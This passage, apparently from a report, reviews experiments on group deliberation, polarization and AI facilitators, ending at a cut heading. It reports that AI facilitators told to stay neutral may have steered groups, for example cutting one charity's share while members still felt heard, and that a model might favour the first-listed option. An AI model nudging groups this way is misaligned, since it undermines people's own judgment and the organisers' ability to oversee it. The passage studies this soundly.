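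Goyal and colleagues also measured how often two people swapped places, as when Ana favours a proposal more than Ben does before the discussion but less than he does afterwards. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped, so the share that swapped is (1 − τ) ÷ 2.

| | τ, deliberators | τ, comparison group | Pairs that swapped, deliberators | Pairs that swapped, comparison group |
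|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.248 | 0.296 | 37.6% | 35.2% |
| 2023 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 33.7% | 30.8% |

On nearly every question, swapping was more common after deliberation, which suggests that some people really reconsidered. But the difference was only two or three pairs in a hundred, and most of the swapping happened without any discussion. Before treating changed answers as a sign of deep reflection, one needs to know how much people's answers change without it.

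### Like-minded groups with rules

Random assignment makes most groups in these polls politically mixed, so the polls cannot show whether good rules would protect a like-minded group. Researchers in Finland tested this in 2012 with a discussion of immigration. They surveyed a random sample of adults around the city of Turku, scored each person from 0 (most opposed to immigration) to 14 (most in favour), and left out people near the middle. The 207 who took part formed ten groups of supporters, five groups of opponents, and eleven mixed groups of four supporters and four opponents. Every group heard the same factual briefing and had about four hours with a trained moderator, who read out rules about respecting other people's opinions and giving reasons. A control group only filled in the questionnaires.

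| Change in score | Like-minded group | Mixed group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of immigration | +0.67 | +1.8 | +0.49 |
| Supporters of immigration | Slight rise | No significant change | −0.51 |

The opponents who talked only to one another became more favourable to immigration, the reverse of group polarization. But this is weak evidence that the rules worked, because opponents in the control group moved almost as far without talking to anyone. By the end of the day, the discussion had added only about 0.2 points on a 14-point scale, although the like-minded opponents had moved 1.1 points three weeks later. The result was worse among supporters. Their like-minded groups rose slightly while supporters in the control group fell by half a point, so they polarized by more than half a point relative to people who did not talk.

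Supporters in like-minded groups became more extreme only if they had learned nothing about immigration during the day, which suggests that the briefing may have protected the others. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) found no difference in social background, thinking or emotions between people who polarized and people who moderated in a Finnish immigration experiment, so these traits may not help organisers identify the people likely to polarize and seat them with care.

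Every discussion group in the 2012 experiment had rules and a moderator, so the experiment could not show what the rules did. Finnish researchers tested this in 2014 by having 187 Finnish speakers discuss the status of Swedish, which a small minority speaks and all Finnish pupils must study. The participants talked in like-minded groups, half with rules and a moderator and half without. *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that groups tended to become more extreme only when they had no rules or moderator. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports the same result for discussions about a linguistic minority, held both online and face to face. The research teams and subjects overlap so much that it is safer to count this as one finding than as two.

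The moderators' instructions may explain why this works. Moderators encouraged members to examine their own arguments critically and to consider that people outside the group held other views, perhaps with good reason. In the earlier example, where five speakers knew only seven of the ten arguments, such instructions would prompt them to look for the other three. A moderator can't supply arguments that nobody present can think of, but can get members to voice arguments they would otherwise leave out.

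Discussion rules may not always be necessary. Jachimowicz and Puppe gave each of 216 people, mostly students, ten points worth €5 in total and asked how many they would keep rather than give to a local refugee organisation. Participants first decided alone, then chatted anonymously in groups of three for up to 15 minutes, voted on a common figure, and decided alone again. The groups had no moderator and no briefing.

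| Points kept, on average | Alone | In the group | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded selfish groups | 9.04 | 7.19 | 8.58 |
| Like-minded generous groups | 2.94 | 3.42 | 2.86 |

The selfish groups kept nearly two points fewer, whereas group polarization would have made them keep more. The change in the generous groups was too small to distinguish from chance. The return to 8.58 in the final round shows that the selfish groups' drop was mostly not the artefact of asking twice, which would have lasted. It also suggests that the discussion changed what people were willing to vote for in company more than what they wanted. Dividing money has an obvious fair answer, an even split, which probably pulled both kinds of group towards the middle. A question such as how many refugees to admit has no such answer, so the result may not carry over to political questions.

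### Which ingredient does the work?

Deliberative Polls combine mixed membership, moderation and information, and do not require a joint verdict, so we cannot tell from their success which of these features an AI-free body can do without. Two large American events illustrate the difficulty.

On 26 June 2010, the organisation AmericaSpeaks brought together nearly 3,000 people in 19 cities to discuss the federal budget. It assigned them at random to tables of about ten, so some tables were more conservative than others by chance. People moved towards the views of those they sat with. The researchers who analysed the event found no sign that conservatives reacted more strongly than moderates to a conservative table, or liberals to a liberal one, and they concluded that the law of group polarization did not hold there. Their test is narrower than it sounds, because if everyone moves towards their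 table, a liberal at a solidly liberal table still ends up further left than a similar liberal at a mixed one. Every table had moderators and balanced reading material, so only membership varied.

In September 2019, another Deliberative Poll, called America in One Room, gathered 526 registered voters in Dallas for a long weekend. A control group of 844 answered the same questionnaire, and their answers hardly changed. Democrats and Republicans at the event moved closer together on 22 of 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. The averages below, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), show how the parties moved on two of those 22.

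| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Distance between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |

Democrats became more extreme on refugees and Republicans became more extreme on the minimum wage, as members of like-minded groups usually do, but the parties drew closer on both proposals. The weekend reduced political polarization, the distance between the parties. Organisers who look only at that distance would miss the shifts toward the extremes.

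The control group in Dallas received neither the briefing nor the discussion, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole weekend rather than of either part alone. In earlier polls that separated the two, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Reading alone is therefore not enough to change opinions much, though it may still be necessary.

*Deliberation and polarization* (2023) reviews 80 empirical studies from political science, psychology and communication research. Discussion increased polarization in 29 of them and reduced it in 31. The direction of the effect depends heavily on how researchers set up the discussion.

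| Type of study | Polarization rose | Polarization fell | All studies of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | 7 | 3 | 11 |
| Mixed groups | 11 | 23 | 42 |
| With a facilitator | 11 | 24 | 46 |
| Without a facilitator | 14 | 4 | 25 |

Mixed membership and facilitators both seem to work in the table, but their effects are hard to separate because the two tend to occur together. Political scientists usually study mixed, facilitated groups with briefing papers, and 23 of their 39 studies found less polarization. Psychologists usually study short, unguided discussions, and only 3 of their 19 studies did. The reviewers add that each field may be more likely to publish the results it expects. They also counted studies of hostility between camps together with studies of opinions, so a study in which people came to like their opponents more counts as finding less polarization even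 if nobody changed their view of the policy.

Taken together, the experiments isolate some ingredients much better than others:

| Ingredient | Experiments that vary it alone | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed membership | The Finnish immigration experiment and the AmericaSpeaks tables | How much it helps when nobody moderates |
| Rules and a moderator | The Finnish language experiment, which varied the two together | Whether either would work without the other |
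| Balanced information | Polls in which some people only received information | Whether groups polarize when they discuss without it |
| No joint verdict | None of these | Whether asking for a verdict makes a group polarize |

The last row matters because most real assemblies have to produce a recommendation. The political scientists behind the 21 polls think that seeking a joint decision encourages members to go along with an emerging majority. That is plausible, but Jachimowicz and Puppe found that relaxing the requirement to agree made little difference. One rule required a unanimous vote for any money to change hands. The other used the middle vote, so members did not have to agree, yet 29 of the 37 groups under that rule voted unanimously.

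Good rules also leave a lot to chance. Goyal and colleagues examined a 2021 Deliberative Poll of 617 people from American colleges, held in 116 online groups, and had a language model rate each of 6,232 statements as opposing the proposal (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2). Where the average statement was half a point more supportive, the group's opinion rose by about 0.8 points more on a scale of 0 to 10. Even people who had said nothing on the topic shifted in the same direction. The link was stronger when speakers backed up their positions with examples or anecdotes, but new ideas made no measurable difference. The researchers did not control what people said, so some members may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken accordingly. But if what people happen to say does change others' opinions, two equally well-run bodies can still reach different conclusions.

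### Remedies for lost facts and cascades

The studies above measured opinions, so they provide little evidence on whether groups leave facts unmentioned or follow the first speakers. Deliberative Polls may reduce these errors too, but organisers can also use remedies that target them directly.

The easiest rule to adopt is to have everyone write down a judgment before anyone speaks. In the bridge model, independent judgments made wrong answers much rarer. But in 2010 the psychologists Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt reported experiments in which people who learned one another's preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts that followed and made worse decisions on hidden profiles. Organisers should therefore keep the opening judgments sealed and share what people know instead.

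A form that asks for facts as well as a verdict could help greatly with the clinic. If asking Farah, Goran and Hana to list everything they knew about each site raised each fact's chance of being mentioned from 30% to 90%, all three advantages of the school would come out 73% of the time instead of 2.7%. But people list what they think is relevant, so Farah may still leave out the width of the doors. She is more likely to include it if the form asks about each site separately, including the one she does not favour.

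If everyone votes at the same moment, nobody can copy an earlier vote, and if the vote is also secret, nobody has to fear the disapproval that swayed many of Solomon Asch's participants. But secrecy means that members no longer have to defend their votes, and nobody can ask an unknown dissenter what the others have missed. Organisers can make up for much of this loss by leaving space for reasons on the ballot paper and reading them out without names before a second vote.

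Private facts are easier to raise when members know who is informed about what. In 1995 Garold Stasser, Dennis Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum gave groups of three a murder mystery in which each member had extra clues about one suspect. Groups discussed more of those clues when everyone knew which member had extra clues about which suspect. An organiser could do the same by introducing Farah as the nurse and Goran as the electrician. But people may defer to a recognised expert on matters outside the expertise. In the bridge model, a first speaker who was only slightly better informed than the rest made the group worse, because everyone followed. Experts should therefore share their facts early and wait until later to give their verdicts.

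Disagreement also brings out facts, and real disagreement seems to do so better than an appointed devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that groups with a genuine dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups in which someone played devil's advocate. But small groups drawn at random often contain no dissenter. If 20% of the public oppose a proposal, a group of five will have no opponent 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time, and a group of twelve about 7% of the time.

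Organisers can use the sealed opening judgments to seat people so that more tables include someone on each side. If 5 of 25 members oppose the proposal, seating one at each of five tables gives every table a dissenter, but a lone dissenter finds it hard to resist a majority. Seating two at one table and three at another gives each of them an ally, as in Asch's experiment, but leaves three tables with no opponent. Moving people between tables halfway through the day gives more members a chance to hear a dissenter who has an ally.

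### Several tables instead of one

Splitting a body into separate groups and combining their answers limits the damage that any one cascade can do. In an experiment that Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported in 2018, 5,180 people at a live event in Buenos Aires answered factual questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then by agreeing on answers in groups of five. The average of the groups' answers was much more accurate than the average of the individual answers. Even the average from four groups, or twenty people, was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

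The bridge model shows part of the reason. Suppose that the 25 members sit at five tables of five and answer in turn at each table, with each table reporting its majority view. A single table goes wrong about 24.9% of the time, which is no better than the whole body answering in one long line. But the tables go wrong independently, and at least three of the five must do so for the body to be wrong:

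| How 25 people decide about the bridge | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| All answer in turn | 24.7% |
| Five separate tables answer in turn, and the majority of tables wins | 10.3% |
| All judge independently, and the majority wins | 1.7% |

Independent votes still do best in this model because members exchange only verdicts. The groups in Buenos Aires did better than independent individuals, presumably because they also exchanged reasons and could discard implausible estimates.

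Separate tables have a serious weakness when the problem is a hidden profile. Suppose Farah, Goran and Hana belong to a body of 25, and each knows an advantage of the school that no other member knows. If organisers seat everybody at random at five tables of five, the chance that all three sit together is 4/24 × 3/23, or about 2%. Otherwise no table has all the facts, and every table may choose the station. Their agreement would then look like strong confirmation of that choice. This problem did not arise in the Buenos Aires experiment, because no group needed a fact that only a member of another group knew.

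The obvious fix is for tables to report facts and reasons, but not verdicts, to the whole body before anyone votes. This makes the tables somewhat less independent, since a striking report from one will influence all the others. The fix also depends on what the tables choose to report. Assaad and Hahn's simulated reasoners stayed divided when they shared only their best evidence, so tables should report everything they found relevant, including points against the option they prefer.

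The Finnish experiments also support each half of a plan drawn from Sunstein's case for enclaves, in which quieter members meet separately before they join mixed groups. In the language experiment, rules and a moderator kept like-minded groups from becoming more extreme, and opponents of immigration changed their views most when they met the other side. But neither experiment put the same people through both stages, and members who first spend time agreeing with one another might listen less in the mixed groups. A secret questionnaire between the two stages would show whether their views had hardened.

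### The people who manage the discussion

All these remedies depend on people, who write the briefing, pick the experts, assign members to tables and decide when a speaker has gone on too long. These people can push members towards a conclusion much as a steering AI would, perhaps unintentionally. The review of the 80 studies considers this possibility for facilitators, who may convey the researchers' hopes to the group. Part of facilitation's apparent success could therefore come from members moderating their views to oblige the researchers, and the studies cannot show how much.

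Briefings raise a similar problem. To keep the material balanced, the organisers of the Finnish immigration experiment left out politically controversial subjects, such as statistics about crime and unemployment, which opponents of immigration might have thought the most relevant. Every significant change among the discussion groups was towards a more favourable view of immigration, but the experiment cannot show how much of this change would have occurred if the briefing had covered crime. The researchers doubted that people were giving answers they thought respectable, because the questionnaires were anonymous and the like-minded opponents continued to become more favourable for weeks afterwards.

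The organisers of America in One Room took more precautions. Experts with opposing views checked the briefing, and moderators were trained not to reveal their opinions. Views on immigration still moved strongly in one direction, but Democrats' support for a bond for every newborn child, a proposal associated with a Democratic candidate, fell from 62% to 21%. A briefing with a simple left-wing slant probably would not have caused that fall. The briefing may still have favoured some arguments on each subject in ways that no reviewer noticed.

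If organisers manage an AI-free body closely, it is less prone to polarization, lost facts and cascades, but its answer depends more on a few people's judgment about what counts as balanced. Replicate bodies won't expose a slanted briefing if all of them read it, because the slant pushes every body the same way.

Organisers can expose a briefing's influence by varying the briefing between bodies. Suppose that two teams with different sympathies each write one, and that four bodies of 25 use each version. The four bodies with one briefing finish at an average of 6.8 out of 10, and the four with the other at 5.9. If members' full-consideration views have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, as in the earlier example, the difference between the averages of two randomly chosen sets of 100 people has a standard deviation of 2.5 × √(2/100), or about 0.35 points. The gap of 0.9 is more than twice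 that, so the briefing probably accounts for some of it, although chance events in the eight separate discussions could also have contributed. Organisers can test moderators in the same way, by assigning them to bodies at random and comparing the results. The briefing test requires eight bodies and 200 members, where one body of 25 might have seemed enough.

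## What does AI help change when the AI does not know the answer?

The people who run an unassisted discussion can push its members towards a conclusion, and so can an AI that favours one. An AI that gives process-only assistance has no answer to push. Suppose Farah, Goran and Hana use a facilitator that has no information about the station site or the old school. Hana has said little, so the facilitator asks her what she knows about each site. She mentions the empty car park, Farah and Goran add the facts that only they knew, and the group switches to the school. The facilitator can hardly have steered them towards it, because it knew nothing about either site. Between them, the members already knew the reasons for choosing the school, but they would have missed them without the prompt.

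When help from an AI that does not know the answer changes a group's conclusion, the most likely explanation is a fault in the unassisted discussion. But even an AI that knows nothing about the options can change the conclusion by hurrying members into agreement or by repeatedly naming the option listed first. The inference therefore depends on both what the AI knew and what it wrote.

### A facilitator that could not see the ratings

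In the hiring experiment that Córdova and colleagues reported in November 2026, 138 groups of three strangers met by text chat to choose one of three invented candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ratings on ten criteria, such as teaching and funding. The researchers told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Candidate A had four, and B and C had three each. Everyone saw the ratings on four criteria, and each member also saw the ratings on two more that the others did not. One member's information favoured A, another's B and the third's C.

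Some groups had no AI. In the others, each new message prompted the language model GPT-5 to score from 0 to 100 how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, to encourage a quiet member, or to play devil's advocate against an emerging agreement. If the highest score passed 70, the model wrote the corresponding message, either to the whole group or privately to one member, depending on the condition. The model had the names of the criteria on which members held private ratings, but not the ratings.

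When the AI wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) chose the best candidate, and the same number did when it wrote to members privately. Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) did. Across both kinds of help, the improvement was 24 percentage points, though with so few groups the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 to 41.

The extra facts that groups shared do not fully explain the improvement. On average, unaided groups voiced 1.7 private facts about the best candidate, groups with private AI messages 1.9, and groups with a shared facilitator 2.3. Only the last figure was clearly higher than the first, yet both kinds of help worked equally well. After adjusting for how much each group talked, AI help also raised the number of messages expressing agreement with a choice by 57% to 59%. Agreement mattered because a group counted as correct only if all three members separately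 voted for A, the best candidate. The first row of the table below comes directly from the results, and the other two are calculated from the odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues give for unanimous voting.

| How the three members voted | No AI | AI writes to members privately | AI writes to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All for the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
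| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Unanimous groups were right about equally often in every condition, 65% of the time without AI and 70% and 68% in the two AI conditions. The AI mainly turned split groups into unanimous ones. This helped, since 11 of the 14 or 15 additional unanimous groups in each AI condition were right. But the AI mostly corrected a failure to reach agreement, and only partly a shared mistake. Counting majority votes might have shown a smaller improvement, because two members of a split group may already have favoured the right answer.

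The AI did not know the answer, but its instructions for summaries gave it some help. They included a sample layout that counted each candidate's exceptional ratings. That count determined the right answer, so a good summary came close to working it out from whatever members had said. This help was legitimate, but it was possible only because the researchers had announced what to count.

The devil's advocate is less worrying. The model's instructions were to pick a rival to the group's favourite and give strong reasons for it. If the favourite is right one time in three, a rival picked at random from the other two options is also right one time in three (2/3 × 1/2). Arguing for such a rival would help only by making members look at the facts again.

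The published materials labelled the best candidate A, so a model with a slight bias toward the first option would have helped these groups by luck. In 19 groups, no member had seen more exceptional ratings for A than for each of the other candidates by the end of the discussion. Of these, 1 of the 8 groups without AI still chose A unanimously, compared with 6 of the 11 with AI. The samples are small, and A may have been tied for first in some groups, but the results suggest that something besides the facts contributed to the choice. Repeating the experiment with shuffled labels would show whether the label did.

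### More facts, but no better decisions

Alsobay and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested a similar idea on a harder problem and found no improvement. Their 281 groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Some groups had no help. Others saw one message at the start saying that members might have different information and should share all of it. A third set had an extra participant as a facilitator, and a fourth had GPT-4o in that role. Neither the human facilitators nor GPT-4o received any facts about the cities.

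The AI followed its instructions. It posted every 90 seconds, in messages that averaged 79 words against the human facilitators' 9, and 68% of its messages addressed a member by name, compared with 25% of theirs. AI-facilitated groups mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than unaided groups did. All five members contributed something new in 61% of the AI-facilitated groups, against 39% of the unaided ones. But 23% of the AI-facilitated groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of the unaided groups, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 21% of those that saw the message. These differences could be due to chance. The results are compatible with the AI having lowered the share of groups that chose the best city by up to 23 percentage points or raised it by up to 6, so an improvement as large as the one in the hiring experiment is very unlikely.

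The researchers also worked out which city each group should have chosen from the facts it mentioned, adding a point for each good fact and subtracting one for each bad fact. By that count, the best city led in 60% of unaided groups and 63% of groups with the AI. Among unaided groups, about twice as many had mentioned facts that favoured the best city as chose it. A point for or against the city that members had originally favoured was associated with the final choice almost twice as strongly as a point for or against the best city. This fits the earlier finding that people judge new facts in light of their existing preferences. A facilitator that only draws out facts does not address that bias.

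The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Choosing a professor | Choosing a host city |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 3 | 5 |
| What members' own facts favoured | A different candidate for each member, including the best one | The same second-best city for every member |
| How to tell which option is best | The most "exceptional" ratings, as announced | Members judged how much each fact mattered |
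| Pay | A bonus if all three chose the best candidate | A flat fee |
| AI model | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
| When the AI wrote | When it rated a message as useful | Every 90 seconds, and when members addressed it |
| Challenge to the group's favourite | Yes | No |
| What counted as the group's decision | A unanimous vote | The choice that most members reported |
| Correct without AI | 33% | 31% |
| Correct with AI | 57% | 23% |

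Members' starting preferences probably matter most. In the pilot-choosing experiment described earlier, groups did far better when one member preferred the right candidate than when all of them preferred the same wrong one. Members who disagree have something to explain to one another, and a facilitator can help them finish explaining it. By contrast, 254 of the 281 groups in the host-city experiment reported a unanimous decision, so there were few disagreements for an AI to help resolve. Those groups needed a reason to doubt their favourite, and the AI had no instructions to give them one.

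Payment is a weaker explanation, since the paid groups described earlier mostly failed too. The newer model and its better-timed messages may also have helped, but no experiment has varied these features one at a time. As a next step, Córdova and colleagues suggest giving members a shared wrong preference. Running their own facilitator on that task would show whether its devil's advocate can break a false agreement.

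Unaided groups failed about two-thirds of the time in both experiments, but adding an AI produced a wide gap between assisted and unaided groups in one experiment and no gap in the other. An AI-free body can therefore be badly wrong even when there is no gap, because the assisted body is making the same mistake.

### Automated and human moderators

The host-city experiment used untrained participants as its human facilitators, so it does not show how an AI compares with a professional. A Finnish trial offers some evidence on a simpler kind of automation. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the platform used in the trial, which Stanford researchers built for Deliberative Polls. The software manages the speaking queue and the agenda, and privately encourages quiet members to speak, but gives no opinions. The trial randomly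 assigned participants to meet in person with a human moderator, by video call with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three conditions.

This suggests that replacing a moderator with neutral software does little to change the views people end up with. It does not show how much either helps, because no group in the trial talked without moderation. Gelauff and colleagues explain that the platform can also go beyond managing the queue, by analysing the conversation and suggesting to a quiet member an argument the group has discussed least. An organiser who wanted an AI-free body on this platform would have to switch that feature off, because software that chooses an argument for somebody to raise is contributing to the content of the discussion.

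### Reflection before discussion

Organisers can also offer AI help before members meet. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, studied 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three disputed policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people on Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) to work, or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. For seven minutes beforehand, some participants talked with an AI that asked what they thought, what they actually knew and how an opponent might reason; some wrote answers to the same questions alone; and the rest watched an unrelated video.

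People who reflected alone ended up with slightly more extreme views than those who had watched the video, by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (d = 0.14, a small effect). They also felt they understood the policy less well. The finding about extremity is fragile because it is one of 18 comparisons that the researchers made at that stage without correcting for their number, and about one in 20 such comparisons looks significant by chance. The difference in extremity had also disappeared by the end of the group discussion.

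This matters for the advice that members of an AI-free body should write down their views before anyone speaks. If writing alone does harden opinions, the effect seems to be small and short-lived when members then talk to people who disagree with them, but a body of like-minded people would not have that disagreement to undo it.

The AI-guided participants then had better discussions, as measured by an index of giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and seeking agreement. About 62% of their groups scored above the median group in the video condition, compared with the 50% expected if there were no difference (d = 0.31). The improvement came from groups that contained both supporters and opponents, and groups whose members started on the same side did not benefit.

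One reason for caution is that the same model, Google's Gemma 4, talked to participants beforehand and scored their discussions afterwards. If it gives higher scores to a style of arguing that it encouraged, the index would rise even if participants' thinking had not improved. The researchers compared its scores with another Google model's and had people check 108 messages, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

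The three conditions barely differed in how far people's opinions moved overall:

| Average change in opinion, on a 7-point scale | AI-guided reflection | Written reflection | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| During reflection or the video | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| From the beginning to the end of the experiment | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

AI-guided participants changed their views more before the discussion and less during it, but the total change was about the same. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer people. Two groups can change by the same amount in opposite directions, but here the direction was also the same. People moved on average towards opposing facial recognition and Medicaid work requirements whether or not they had talked to the AI. Together these results are fair evidence against a strong push, at least from an AI instructed to stay neutral.

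Using the AI did not eliminate group polarization. In the 88 groups whose members started on the same side, the average extremity of their views rose during discussion from 2.08 to 2.39 out of 3. It rose by 0.24 in groups that had used the AI, 0.35 after written reflection and 0.36 after the video, but these differences could be due to chance. In groups with members on both sides, average extremity hardly changed. The make-up of the group mattered much more than the preparation, as it did in the studies of mixed and like-minded groups without AI.

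### Whom people choose to talk to

Most experiments keep people in assigned groups. In real assemblies, members also choose whom to sit with at lunch, and may drift towards people who agree with them. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, studied this sorting with 711 people in 80 online sessions. In each of four rounds, participants chatted about a disputed topic for three minutes in groups of three or four, and could then move to another group or start a new one.

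In some sessions, GPT-4o suggested messages that people could send, edit or ignore. One version was told to reinforce the user's own stance. The other also took account of what the rest of the group thought, and was told to acknowledge their points and find common ground. The researchers measured sorting by the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group, from −1 to 1.

The correlation fell by 0.135 with the version that considered other people's views. The version built around the user's own stance did not significantly change it, though the average views of different groups moved further apart than they did without AI. Later sessions gave people the cooperative advice as a written instruction on the screen, and sorting hardly changed. People seem to need more help carrying out such advice than one line of text.

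The AI's help went beyond process. It never recommended a policy, but it knew people's stances and wrote much of the conversation. With the cooperative version, 37% of messages came from the AI, and people sent nearly all the suggestions they used without changing a word. Only 6.4% of participants in the whole experiment changed their stance during a session, so the change was in who talked to whom.

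In the unaided sessions, the correlation stayed level or rose slightly, so people were not sorting themselves rapidly into like-minded groups. The gap in Huq and colleagues' study therefore arose mainly because the AI mixed people more than they would have mixed themselves, and little of it came from a growing error in the unassisted groups. An organiser of an AI-free body can get much of the same benefit by assigning seats.

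An AI that looks for common ground could push a group that already leans one way further in that direction. The only direct evidence is a pilot by Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Consensus or Diversity?*, with 16 master's students in four groups. Each group discussed one Dutch climate policy with an AI that summarised points of agreement and suggested compromises, and another with an AI that presented arguments from people absent from the discussion, based on a national survey. With the consensus-seeking AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. With the other AI, most groups moved towards the middle.

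Two groups out of four is what a coin toss would produce, and no group talked without an AI, so Xia and colleagues cannot tell whether the consensus-seeking AI made anything worse. The mechanism is plausible, though, because in the earlier example of five speakers who knew only seven of the ten arguments, a summary of their points of agreement would have repeated the one-sided arguments and left out the three that nobody knew.

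### How large is the unassisted error?

The hiring experiment gives the best estimate of how much process-only help can correct. Unaided groups failed 67% of the time and assisted groups 43.5%, so the AI removed just over a third of the failures. The assisted groups still failed too often for their answer to be a good substitute for the right one. In the first section's terms, A was closer to R than U was, but still some distance from it.

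Someone who sees only one body of each kind will learn less than these averages suggest. Suppose that an AI-free and an AI-assisted body work on the same task independently and succeed at the rates in the two experiments:

| Which body finds the best option | Choosing a professor | Choosing a host city |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 18% | 7% |
| Only the AI-assisted body | 38% | 16% |
| Only the AI-free body | 14% | 24% |
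| Neither | 29% | 53% |

When only one of the two bodies finds the best option, it is the assisted one 73% of the time on the hiring task and about 40% of the time on the host-city task. The second figure rests on a difference that may be due to chance, so it is safer to read it as no better than even. How to interpret a gap between the bodies therefore depends on whether the AI's help suits the task, which organisers would need to find out from separate trials.

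It is also much harder to keep an AI from knowing about the options when the question is moral. Córdova and colleagues could do this because they had invented the candidates. No one can do it with euthanasia or the treatment of animals, since a language model has learned from a great deal of writing about both. Organisers can tell the AI not to recommend an answer, as Li and colleagues did, but it will still be able to tell the options apart. Even a neutral question can introduce an argument. In one of Li's conversations about facial recognition, the AI presented an opponent with the argument that quickly identifying suspects is worth the loss of privacy. This was a fair way to make the person think, but the person had not raised that argument.

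Summaries raise a similar difficulty. In the hiring task, everybody knew that four exceptional ratings beat three. But a summary of a debate about euthanasia has to start somewhere, and starting with the number of people who suffer rather than the duty not to kill may influence what members think the question is about. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their kind of help works when there is no decisive fact to bring out or no correct answer.

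One partial solution is to limit what data the software receives. A program that records only who has spoken and for how long, as a speaking queue does, cannot favour either side of a moral question. But it also cannot summarise the arguments or detect that nobody has argued for one side, and these kinds of help might correct the more serious errors.

The experiments were also very short. The hiring groups talked for a median of 7.7 minutes, the host-city groups for ten and the students for 15 on each policy. Nearly all were strangers typing to one another, and none had to live with the decision. Over several weekends the errors of an unassisted body might shrink, because members get to know one another and have time to recall what they left out, or they might grow. The like-minded groups in Li and colleagues' experiment would reach the end of the scale after two more discussions if each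 added as much extremity as the first. They would probably slow down before then, but the experiment measured only one discussion and cannot show when. The effects of AI help are just as hard to project. Before the discussion, the AI-guided participants in the same experiment understood their opponents' reasons better than the video-watchers did, but by the end the difference was no longer significant.

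## How can an AI adviser push a group towards an answer?

The facilitators that helped groups choose a professor did not have the candidates' ratings, so they had little basis for pushing a group towards any one of them. Most advisers, however, know a good deal about the question they help with. Some may also push a group without anyone intending it, and an experiment with real money suggests that telling them to stay neutral does not always prevent this.

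### Dividing money among charities

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three helped to divide $7,200 among nine charities. Each group held three five-minute text discussions, each about three of the charities. Members privately gave their preferred split before and after. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final payout, so members had a reason to compromise.

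The first study compared three AI models. In the second, with 675 people, each group had one discussion without AI, one with an AI facilitator that summarised, and one with an AI facilitator that watched for faults such as hasty agreement or a silent member. Both facilitators ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The summariser was instructed not to suggest figures or take sides, and the fault-finder was instructed not to lead, persuade or introduce ideas.

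On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 28.9 points without AI, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the fault-finder, and the differences could be due to chance. Agreement alone therefore shows no clear effect of the AI, but one charity, the Global Fund for Women, received 5.5 percentage points less with the fault-finder than without AI, and 3.8 points less with the summariser. The larger cut is about a sixth of the 33 points that a charity gets on average in a three-way split.

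After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators' habit of restating members' proposals may have influenced groups. The facilitators often restated even unusual proposals, which may have made an unusual figure look legitimate and given everyone a number to adjust from. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe want to give a charity 35, 30 and 5 points. If they settle on the average, the charity gets 23.3. If the facilitator restates Chloe's figure and the members treat it as a fourth opinion, the charity gets 18.75. That is 4.6 points less, even though the facilitator reported Chloe's view accurately and proposed nothing.

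This may not be the whole explanation. The summariser wrote more than the fault-finder, about 186 words per discussion compared with 120, yet the fault-finder had the larger effect on this charity. Repeating unusual proposals should also raise a charity's share as often as it lowers it, unless those proposals mostly go one way. The fault-finder most often stepped in because members had agreed without giving reasons, so it may have made them reconsider a charity they had supported out of politeness. If so, the AI corrected an error of the unassisted groups.

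The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, because the researchers had chosen the size of the experiment to study agreement. Nine charities and two facilitators allow 18 comparisons, but chance across that many comparisons would not easily produce a result this strong (p < 0.001). However, if the test treated the three members of a group as independent, it overstated the evidence, because people who have just agreed on a split give similar answers. A repeat of the experiment could test this one charity.

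Participants preferred discussions with a facilitator, and many said this was because the facilitator included everyone. However, speaking turns were no more evenly divided than without AI, and members took about 14 turns per discussion instead of 15. Immediately after each discussion, participants rated whether they had felt heard, and the averages were 4.4 out of 5 with either facilitator and 4.5 without one. Members may be pleased with an AI's help even if it steers their group.

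### A mediator that writes the group's statement

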